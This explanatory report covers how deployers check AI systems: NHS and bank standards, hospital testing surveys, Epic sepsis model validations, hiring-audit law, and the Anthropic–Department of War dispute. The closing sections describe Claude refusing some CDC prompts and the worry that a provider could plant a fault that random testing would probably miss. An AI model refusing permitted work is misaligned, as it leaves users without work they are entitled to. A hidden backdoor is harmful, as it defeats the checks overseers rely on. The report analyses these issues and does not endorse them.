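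The manufacturer must keep clinical safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The documents include a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, and a safety case report, which argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. For suppliers that NHS England assesses centrally, its *Clinical Safety* requirements add that these documents must be good enough for the user to make its own informed risk assessment. If a centrally assessed product passes, NHS England issues a Clinical Authority to Release.

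The user then has to check that the manufacturer has met its standard and assess the risks of using the product locally. If the standards aren't met, the NHS tells hospitals, "you should not adopt it." The EU's AI Act doesn't explicitly tell them to refuse.

In the sepsis example, the integrator's hazard log might include "the assistant misses sepsis because of unusual abbreviations". The hospital would recognise that its night notes use such abbreviations and ask for a test. If the integrator had never thought of abbreviations, the hospital would have to think of them itself. A hospital could also complete a risk assessment without testing its safeguards. It could list missed sepsis as a hazard, name the nurse's judgement as the safeguard and never measure how often nurses catch sepsis that the assistant hasn't flagged.

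Both standards may soon change. NHS England held a consultation on them, which closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. The trade publication HTN reports that the reasons include the growing exchange of data between organisations and the way companies now develop software, in short cycles of continuous improvement. The survey asked whether different standards should replace the current pair. Frequent updates are a particular problem for the user's assessment, which may describe a version that has since been replaced.

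### Banks: the buyer must challenge the vendor's model

US banks have long used statistical models bought from vendors, for example to score loan applicants. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the best-known guidance on such models, SR 11-7 of 2011, with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have the standing to make people act on their findings, including by changing the model. A separate reporting line is not enough to meet this standard, because a junior statistician in another department may be independent and still have no influence on the launch.

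A bank generally validates a model before first using it. If the business need is urgent, the bank may use the model before validating it, but should tell those affected about the model's limits and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The same principles apply to a vendor's model, even though the vendor may withhold its code and data. The bank should try to understand the model's design, compare its results with actual outcomes and document any changes it makes to suit its business.

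Two limits make the guidance much less useful for AI. It isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they may still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, because the regulators consider these too new and fast-changing. A bank that builds an assistant on a laboratory's general-purpose model therefore can't rely on it. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced that the regulators would ask for information on such systems.

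In November 2026, the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", as the government now calls AI. The OCC (2026) suggests basing controls on the consequences of failure rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) highlights the framework's suggestions that banks authorize someone to approve a system at important stages, and that they test how they would suspend it and work without it. But the framework is not binding, so banks don't have to follow these suggestions.

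| Field | First check | Second check | Who can refuse | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear facilities | Contractor | Separate federal review, now only in some cases | Official who approves the start | One review since August |
| US major weapons | Developmental tests, usually with the contractor | Operational tests, largely without the contractor's staff | The department, after the Director reports | Law unchanged, testing office about half its former size |
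| English health software | Manufacturer's safety case | User's own risk assessment | The user | Both standards under review |
| US banks' vendor models | Vendor | Bank's validation | The bank | Not enforceable; excludes generative AI |

### Is an independent reviewer worth the cost?

Delay is the most serious objection. If the assistant works, it catches no sepsis during the months of review. Hegseth made a similar argument about weapons, and the Department of Energy cut its reviews partly to save staff time. But much of the delay comes from preparation that the project needs anyway, such as training the nurses. The federal nuclear review itself normally takes three weeks. The hospital can also start using the assistant on one ward during the day and extend it to nights later, which is safer than skipping the review.

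Expertise is harder to find. A prison hospital may have nobody who can calculate a confidence interval, let alone question a language model's test results. According to the Federal Reserve's guidance, a validation's quality depends on its rigour, not on where the validators sit in the organisation. This is partly true, because an outsider who knows nothing about sepsis or software will find very little. But the people who built or bought the assistant share the same assumptions about it, so they can rigorously test the wrong thing. The nuclear order requires reviewers to be independent and to have worked in the technical area they assess. Several prison hospitals could share one suitable reviewer, or a doctor from one could review another's assistant.

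Critics also object to paying for the same tests twice. The hospital shouldn't repeat the integrator's study of thousands of patients, and couldn't. It should read that study critically and test what is different about its own ward: the notes, the rate of sepsis and the staff. Under the two English standards, the user likewise starts from the manufacturer's documents.

Reusing the provider's evidence is risky because a reviewer who has read the integrator's results may adopt the integrator's idea of success. Defence law guards against this by barring contractors from setting the criteria. The hospital can do the same with little effort by writing down its pass marks before it sees the integrator's figures. Defence law also charges operational tests to the weapon's own budget. The hospital could pay an outside evaluator from the project's budget but let its clinical safety lead choose the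 evaluator, so that the project manager can't pick a lenient one.

If money is short, the hospital should spend it on an independent reviewer to sort the open faults and write the recommendation. The integrator and the ward can run most of the tests themselves, provided the reviewer can see the raw results and ask them to repeat a test.

### Go and no-go criteria for the prison hospital

The hospital's medical director should make the final decision, because the medical director is responsible for patients' care. The clinical safety lead writes the recommendation. The prison governor can block the launch on security grounds but can't approve it on medical grounds. The integrator signs a statement that the assistant is ready for review, listing every fault it knows about. In a US federal prison, the official who accepts the security risk should also see the clinical evidence, and the medical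 director should see the security conditions.

These criteria are examples, and the hospital would have to set its own figures.

| Subject | Go | No-go |
|---|---|---|
| Staging record | Every line has an owner and current evidence | Any line is blank or out of date |
| Accuracy | Tests on the ward's own notes show no pattern of missed cases | Misses cluster around one abbreviation, shift or group of patients |
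| Number of alerts | The smallest night shift can check every expected alert in time | Nobody has estimated the number at the ward's own rate of sepsis |
| Staff training | Everyone on the first month's rota, including agency staff, has handled a true alert, a false one and an outage under observation | The only evidence is an attendance list |
| Fallback | Staff have worked a full shift without the assistant, and routine observations continue | The hospital has already cut the observations that the assistant was meant to support |
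| Authority to stop | The nurse in charge can switch the assistant off at any hour without asking, and has practised doing so | Only the host can switch it off, or a manager has to agree first |
| Support | The integrator and host answered a test call at night | Nobody answers after six |
| Open faults | All pre-start faults are fixed; the rest have an owner and a date | The project manager reclassified a fault to meet the launch date |

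Training should include cases in which the assistant gives no alert. A nurse who has seen only correct alerts may take silence as a sign that the patient is well. At a sensitivity of 90%, the assistant misses one in ten patients with sepsis, so nurses have to keep checking for it themselves.

Stopping the assistant should be easy, and restarting it should require more authority. A nurse who suspects a fault at night should be able to switch the assistant off without proving the fault first, because switching it off does little harm if the fallback works. Nobody should blame the nurse if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Only the medical director should be able to turn the assistant back on. Under the nuclear order, a federal official likewise has to approve the restart after the department shuts a facility down for safety reasons, even though the contractor can approve many other restarts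 itself.

The medical director may also approve a limited start, for example on the day shift only and with a doctor checking every alert. The approval should state what result would justify the next step. It should also have an end date, because without one a trial can turn into ordinary use just because nobody stopped it. If the medical director refuses approval, they should list the faults to fix, who will fix them and the date of the next review.

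## Do deployers carry out the checks that are left to them?

Many deployers test the AI they use, but those with the least money and expertise test least often. The best evidence comes from US hospitals, because a national survey covered their testing in both 2023 and 2024. There is less evidence about employers and government agencies, and it is harder to interpret.

### How many hospitals test on their own patients

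In *Health Affairs*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,425 hospitals' 2023 answers to an information technology survey that the American Hospital Association sends to the chief executive of every US hospital. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, which estimate, for example, a patient's risk of sepsis or of missing an appointment. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 61% of the hospitals using these models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias, which means making more mistakes about some groups of patients than about others.

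The federal health IT office, ONC, published newer figures in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI in their record systems had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy, and 74% had tested at least a few for bias. Fewer had tested all or most of their models, with 71% doing so for accuracy (up from 63% a year earlier) and 57% for bias (up from 44%). Nong's figures seem to match this stricter measure, so comparing her 61% with the later 82% would exaggerate the progress.

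Most of the improvement came from hospitals that were already ahead. The table shows the share of hospitals in each group that tested, apparently by the stricter measure. Critical access hospitals have fewer than 25 beds and are far from any other hospital.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a hospital group | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
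| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Critical access | 59% | 59% | 41% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 63% | 74% | 45% | 60% |
| Uses the leading record software | 69% | 80% | 45% | 64% |
| Uses other record software | 53% | 52% | 42% | 45% |

The wording of the question may explain part of the gap between independent hospitals and the rest. The question covers tests on data from "your hospital or health system". A small hospital in a large group can therefore count a test that the group ran on a university hospital's patients, although that test may reveal little about the small hospital's own patients.

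The survey also relies on self-reported data. About half of hospitals responded in 2024, and 15% of those with predictive AI didn't know how many of their models had been tested for accuracy. The question doesn't cover how many patients a test included, what the results were or whether the test came before the model's first use. ONC's analysis covers non-federal general, children's and cancer hospitals, so it probably provides little information about prison hospitals.

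Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, examined whether hospitals checked most or all of their predictive models for accuracy, checked them for bias, and monitored them after launch. In 2024, 47% did all three and 33% did none. Yet only 3% of hospitals told ONC that nobody was accountable for evaluating their models, and 74% named more than one person or group, so making someone accountable doesn't guarantee that these checks are done.

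Some hospitals that skip these checks are nevertheless adopting newer AI. Of those that did none of the three, 28% already used generative AI in their record systems, and another 19% planned to within a year. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 61% of all hospitals had generative AI in their record systems in 2025, up from about 32% a year earlier. The paper's headline figure of 77% also includes tools outside the record system, which the 2024 survey didn't count.

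The 2025 analysis doesn't report testing rates for generative AI, but they may be low. Only 29% of hospitals with generative AI had developed any of it themselves, compared with 55% for predictive AI, and hospitals that build their own models test more. Generative AI is also harder to test. A hospital can compare a sepsis score with what happened to the patient, but somebody has to read an AI-written discharge summary to find out what it left out.

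### What hospitals found when they tested Epic's sepsis model

In 2018, Epic, which makes the leading US hospital record software, released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

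*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of only 0.63.

One of the researchers said that the two sides had defined sepsis differently and that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he said Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected one. A vendor can therefore report a model's performance honestly without showing whether it will warn anyone in time.

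A test at one hospital can't show how well a model works elsewhere. Other outside tests of the first version produced AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. This time the results supported the vendor's figures, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The old version, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84.

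The results still varied widely between hospitals. For the table, the researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model flagged 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

| Health system | AUC | Score needed for an alert | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
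| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share of cases that Emory caught at 37, so it would have missed many more patients if it had copied Emory's threshold. Neither hospital could have known this without checking its own records.

The last column matters too. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model flagged 60% of the rest, or only about 42% of all cases. A hospital that processes blood tests slowly would probably benefit less from the model, even if its AUC is high.

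The study doesn't show how well the model works without local training, because all four health systems had trained it on their own patients. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently first, but the hospitals were already using the model for care and depended on its alerts.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, did run a silent test before deciding whether to use the second version. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues trained it on about 250,000 local patient encounters, then recorded its scores for 198,494 later ones without showing the scores to doctors or nurses (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). The AUC was 0.89 by the definition of sepsis used in training, but ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three common definitions.

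The overall AUC also depended on the mix of patients. About two-thirds went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis, so most were easy to classify. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC fell to 0.75. A prison hospital that wants to use a sepsis assistant on its wards should therefore ask the integrator for results from admitted patients only.

Many hospitals have kept the old version despite the published results. Dutta and colleagues note that Epic reported 125 organisations using the first version and 78 using the second in May 2025. By August, 95 used the second, but more than 100 still used the first. These counts don't show whether those organisations had tested the old model. Some may have found that it worked well enough, but the rest were relying on a model that had done badly in several outside tests and that its maker had replaced.

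### Skill and money

Hospitals are more likely to test their models if they develop them in-house or have higher profit margins, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Nong's team thinks hospitals that build models test them more because the two tasks take similar skills. About a quarter of hospitals with predictive models used only those from the supplier of their health record software. The hospitals least able to test a model therefore often buy one designed around other hospitals' patients.

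In ONC's figures, though, customers of the leading software company test more than other hospitals do, so buying from a large vendor doesn't necessarily discourage testing. These customers may be richer, or the software may make testing easier, but the survey data aren't enough to separate these explanations.

Some hospitals may also be able to test but see little reason to. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists reasons that Nong's team suggested. Besides cost and a lack of technical capacity, they include the absence of any financial reward, a tendency to underestimate the harm and a belief that nobody requires the tests. These are the researchers' interpretations, because the survey recorded what hospitals did but not why. The reasons matter for policy because training would help a hospital that lacks a statistician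 but not one that thinks testing is optional.

### Access to the model and the data

The Epic studies show that a deployer can measure a model's accuracy without its code, using only the model's scores and the patients' records. But a deployer that lacks access to the model may be unable to find out why it fails or to correct it.

Employers often have less access than hospitals to the information they need for checks. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain a bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, point out that the law places no duties on vendors, which can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. Employers may also lack applicant data that an audit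 needs, because job platforms such as LinkedIn hold it and have no obligation to share it.

Testing each part of a hiring system separately isn't enough either. Under US employment guidelines, a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose one vendor's software reads CVs and another's ranks the candidates who remain, and each passes women at 85% of the rate for men. Each meets the four-fifths rule, but together they pass women at 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, of the rate for men, which is too low. Sharma and Molamohammadi call this kind of problem "evaluation convolution", where nobody can judge the parts separately because the discrimination appears only when they work together.

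They also describe "remediation convolution", in which the employer is legally required to correct the system but only the vendor can change the model. In their fictional example, the vendor buys the company that built its matching model and then uses a different version from the one in its fairness documents. The employer eventually notices that the system is rejecting some groups more often, but nobody can tell whether the cause is the new model, the vendor's platform or the employer's settings.

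Their paper reviews research and law but has no new data on employers, so it shows how these failures can happen but not how often they do. It also analyses Colorado's original AI law, which the state has since repealed.

### Rules that let deployers decide whether they are covered

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that employers were following Local Law 144. Student investigators checked 391 employers and found bias audit reports from only 18 (about 5%). Thirteen had posted the required notice to candidates.

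The 95% did not necessarily all break the law. Local Law 144 covers only tools that play a large enough part in a hiring decision, and employers judge that for themselves. An employer that posts nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that its recruiters' judgement matters more than the software's score, may have obtained an audit and disliked the result, or may be ignoring the law. Wright's team calls this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell these cases apart. The law could require employers that decide they aren't covered to publish their reasons, so that outsiders could at least challenge them.

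US federal agencies have similar freedom, because each decides which of its own systems are high-impact and so need testing under M-25-21. Some of the reclassifications that agencies reported to FedScoop may have been correct. FedScoop relied on the agencies' own accounts, so its article doesn't show whether the reclassified systems were safe or how thoroughly the other agencies tested theirs.

### Weak enforcement

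The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in 2025. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These were only potential cases because the auditors, like Wright's team, had difficulty establishing which tools the law covered. But the difference suggests that employers had little reason to fear an inspection.

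Even a published audit may contain very little information, and a regulator that checks only whether a report exists would still accept it. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite a study of 116 audits in which demographic data were often missing and methods were unclear. Some audits reported who had advanced to the next stage without examining whether the tool had rejected qualified candidates from some groups more often.

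The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, is the newest source of pressure on hospitals to test their AI models. In June 2026, it launched a certification for responsible use of AI that covers reducing risk and bias, and validating and monitoring safety performance. Certification is voluntary (HIT Consultant, 2026). Hospitals that already test their models can apply with little extra work, but an independent hospital without a statistician would have to pay for the tests first and could legally decide not to.

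## Who controls the model once it is on a classified network?

On a classified network, the government decides who uses a model and what they ask it to do. How much the provider can still see, change or stop depends on what the two sides agreed before delivery. In early 2026, the US Department of War had different arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had delivered copies of Claude that it could no longer access, while OpenAI says it runs its own safeguards around its models. A dispute over Anthropic's terms led to two opposite court rulings within a month.

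### What Anthropic controls in Claude Gov

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Department of War has used Claude Gov since March 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot see into or control a model it has delivered. When the department and the cloud companies test a new model, they give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its responses with human responses and with a baseline for the model. Anthropic only responds to the department's feedback and requests.

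Anthropic still influences the model through training. According to the federal appeals ruling in the second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026), Anthropic has disabled some tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a written constitution, with general principles such as respecting privacy and balancing helpfulness against the risk of harm. The results of this training are part of the model, so they remain in the copy on the classified network.

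Anthropic's other means of control is its usage policy. The department's version is looser than the commercial one and allows foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It has always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model might identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack are met and launch the strike by itself.

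Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing either ban. If an analyst used Claude Gov to compile files on thousands of Americans, Anthropic would find out only if somebody told it. The model might refuse because of its training, but the analyst could write the prompt without revealing who the people are.

For a long time, these limits didn't trouble the department. While the limits were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

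### What OpenAI says it controls

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department in February 2026, hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI says it runs its own safety stack in the cloud, updates the classifiers and keeps staff with security clearances involved. A classifier is a separate program that checks prompts or answers and can flag or block them, so OpenAI can change one without retraining the model. To make a comparable change to what Claude Gov refuses, Anthropic would have to train a new model and wait for the department to test it.

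This arrangement depends on a connection to the computers that run OpenAI's safeguards, so it wouldn't work for a copy of the model on a drone that had lost its link to the cloud.

The evidence is stronger for Anthropic's arrangement than for OpenAI's. Anthropic described Claude Gov in sworn declarations, in a lawsuit against an opponent that runs the network and had strong reason to correct any errors. The main evidence for OpenAI's agreement is the company's own account. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in a message to staff, but he was writing about a competitor on the day it won the department's business.

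| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's arrangement, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards outside the model | A monitor records risk scores but can't intervene | OpenAI runs a safety stack in the cloud |
| Changes after delivery | Anthropic supplies a new model, which the department tests | OpenAI updates the classifiers |
| Provider's view of use | None directly | Cleared staff stay involved |
| What the provider must trust | The department will keep to the contract | The safeguards will recognise misuse |
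| What the department must trust | The model contains no hidden fault | The same, and OpenAI won't block legitimate work |

### From refused prompts to an ultimatum

In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. The agency was using the general commercial model, not a version adapted for government. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The California court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or that it was unhappy with the solution. The government still cited the episode repeatedly in its briefs.

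The prison hospital could have the same problem. If a nurse writes that a prisoner swallowed a toxic chemical, a model with safeguards meant for the general public might refuse to process the note, and the ward would get no sepsis alert. The laboratory's staff would not have intended this, and they would not see it happen in a closed cloud.

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War began in autumn 2025, when the two discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

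Amodei justified the ban on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for it and that a mistake could be disastrous. For the surveillance ban, he argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, later described a meeting on 4 December 2025. In his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department could ask for an exception to a ban, but would have to call the company in real time to get it. Michael took this to mean that Anthropic wanted to approve military operations.

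The next disagreement concerned a real operation, the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology in the capture, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Before the department acted against the company, Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

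On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, now titled Secretary of War, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. He met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the department had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel a company to supply what the country needs.

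Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. That same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said he thought they were "very close".

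### Two designations under two statutes

Hegseth used two laws, which define a supply chain risk differently. Each law also led to a different court.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
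| Where Anthropic sued | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, the only court that may hear such cases |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the first designation, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation, although it acknowledged in its order, published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), that the case raised "novel and difficult questions". Its judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of a court managing the military's choice of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

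Meanwhile, the government continued to work with Anthropic. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the administration defended the designation in May while trying to figure out how to use Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, against cyber threats.

### The ruling for Anthropic

Michael had justified the designation in a four-page memo, mainly by arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He repeated this in a declaration on 17 March. A week later, after Anthropic had explained that it had no access to delivered models, he discussed only the risk in new versions. By the summer, the government said it feared that Anthropic might "poison" a future model, meaning deliberately train it to fail. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model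 whose workings are hard to inspect.

The California court found that this left only the government's claim that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin ruled that section 3252 targets covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking questions or openly insisting on contract terms.

She also found faults in the procedure. The law requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures and discuss them in a notice to Congress. Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees contained no such discussion. Under the department's own rules, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract.

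Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She pointed out that Anthropic could easily have corrected the misunderstanding about its access if anyone had asked. The government no longer defended Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

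The ruling doesn't oblige the department to buy Claude. Lin stressed that it may choose any supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another.

The ruling's finding that Anthropic can't reach a delivered model is convincing, because the government stopped contesting it. The ruling is less reassuring about future models. Lin relied on the department's lack of evidence that its tests would miss a planted fault, which doesn't prove that they would find one. If a fault appears in response to one prompt in a million, and the testers try 10,000 prompts at random, the chance that they see it even once is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. A determined saboteur could therefore probably pass the tests. But this risk applies to any provider, including OpenAI, so it is a poor reason to exclude only Anthropic.

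### The ruling for the government

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas that Judge Neomi Rao joined. The court relied on three facts: Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, these restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion", and the disagreement over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would do what it needed. The CDC's refused prompts are probably among the occasions the court mentioned.

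The majority then applied the wider wording of section 4713. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority held that Anthropic manipulates what Claude does, and that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why". A company with good intentions can therefore be a supply chain risk. Anthropic argued that it had no "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the department can't be expected to keep an old model forever.

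They also excused Hegseth for not examining every use of Claude by every contractor before he acted, and said he could choose a clean break to avoid the delay and expense. They held that any failure to give advance notice did no harm, because Anthropic later saw the evidence and responded, and Hegseth still refused to change his mind in June.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should be read alongside neighboring words such as "sabotage", and so should cover only deliberately deceptive acts. The law would then not cover an honest supplier that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

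The majority's reading fits the statute's words, which refer to "any person" and don't require malice for every verb. But it is so broad that any provider that trains a model to refuse some requests, or runs a classifier that blocks prompts, would seem to be manipulating the model. OpenAI says it runs such a classifier on the department's behalf. The statute also requires the secretary to find that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, but that limit is weak if he may break with a provider entirely to avoid the work of looking for them.

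### Where the courts disagree

The two rulings are compatible on what counts as a supply chain risk. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions about section 3252, because that law defines the term more narrowly. The courts disagree mainly about why the department acted.

Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the department had still given it a large contract. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and the department kept negotiating. It acted only after he refused the term. The California court drew the opposite conclusion from much the same events, stressing that the department raised no supply chain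 concern until the dispute became public, and then punished Anthropic the day after Amodei's statement.

The timing can't settle this, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the department in the same public statement. Michael's memo is better evidence, but it supports both courts. He wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on its terms, wanted an approval role, became hostile in the press and questioned an operation. The first two reasons are about the contract, and the third is about speech.

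The government's argument in California is another problem for the majority's account. The government said there was a risk that Anthropic would secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic couldn't have avoided the designation just by accepting the department's terms. If so, the missing contract term can't be the whole explanation.

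On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, and the section 4713 designation remains in force.

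### The case against a supplier's veto

The department's best argument is that commanders answer to an elected president for military operations, whereas a company's executives answer to its owners. It is also unclear exactly what the two bans cover. A missile defence system may have to fire within seconds, and lawyers could argue for days about whether that is lethal autonomous warfare. If the company decides what its ban covers, it has some control over the operation, even if it never intends to use that control. Having to call the company for an exception would make this worse.

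The department also has reason to worry about refusals. Because Anthropic trains Claude on general principles, nobody can write a complete list of what it will refuse. A soldier might discover a refusal during a battle, when there is no time to ask for a better version.

But an "all lawful uses" term wouldn't solve that problem. Refusals come from training and filters, so removing them takes technical work and more testing. The CDC got its prompts answered because Anthropic and its partners adapted the service to the agency's mission. If the department wants predictable behaviour, it needs to test for unnecessary refusals and write an acceptable rate into the contract. It also needs a second model or a manual procedure for when the model refuses.

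The meaning of "lawful" is also unclear in some cases. Under the department's term, its own lawyers would normally decide what the word covers, often in secret. The department would then interpret the limits on its own conduct, just as Anthropic would interpret its own bans.

The department could also have avoided any veto by buying another model. At the appeal hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government can decline to buy a product that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The department answers that this wouldn't remove Claude from its contractors' products. That is a real concern, because a contractor may build Claude into a system the department depends on. But Michael's memo didn't mention this concern, and ordinary procurement rules already restrict the use of some subcontractors.

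### The maker's knowledge of its model

Anthropic's position is strongest on reliability, because the company has seen its models fail during training and testing, including in ways a customer might not think to look for. It should disclose those failures even to a customer with much more operational expertise. In January, Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that Anthropic wasn't second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

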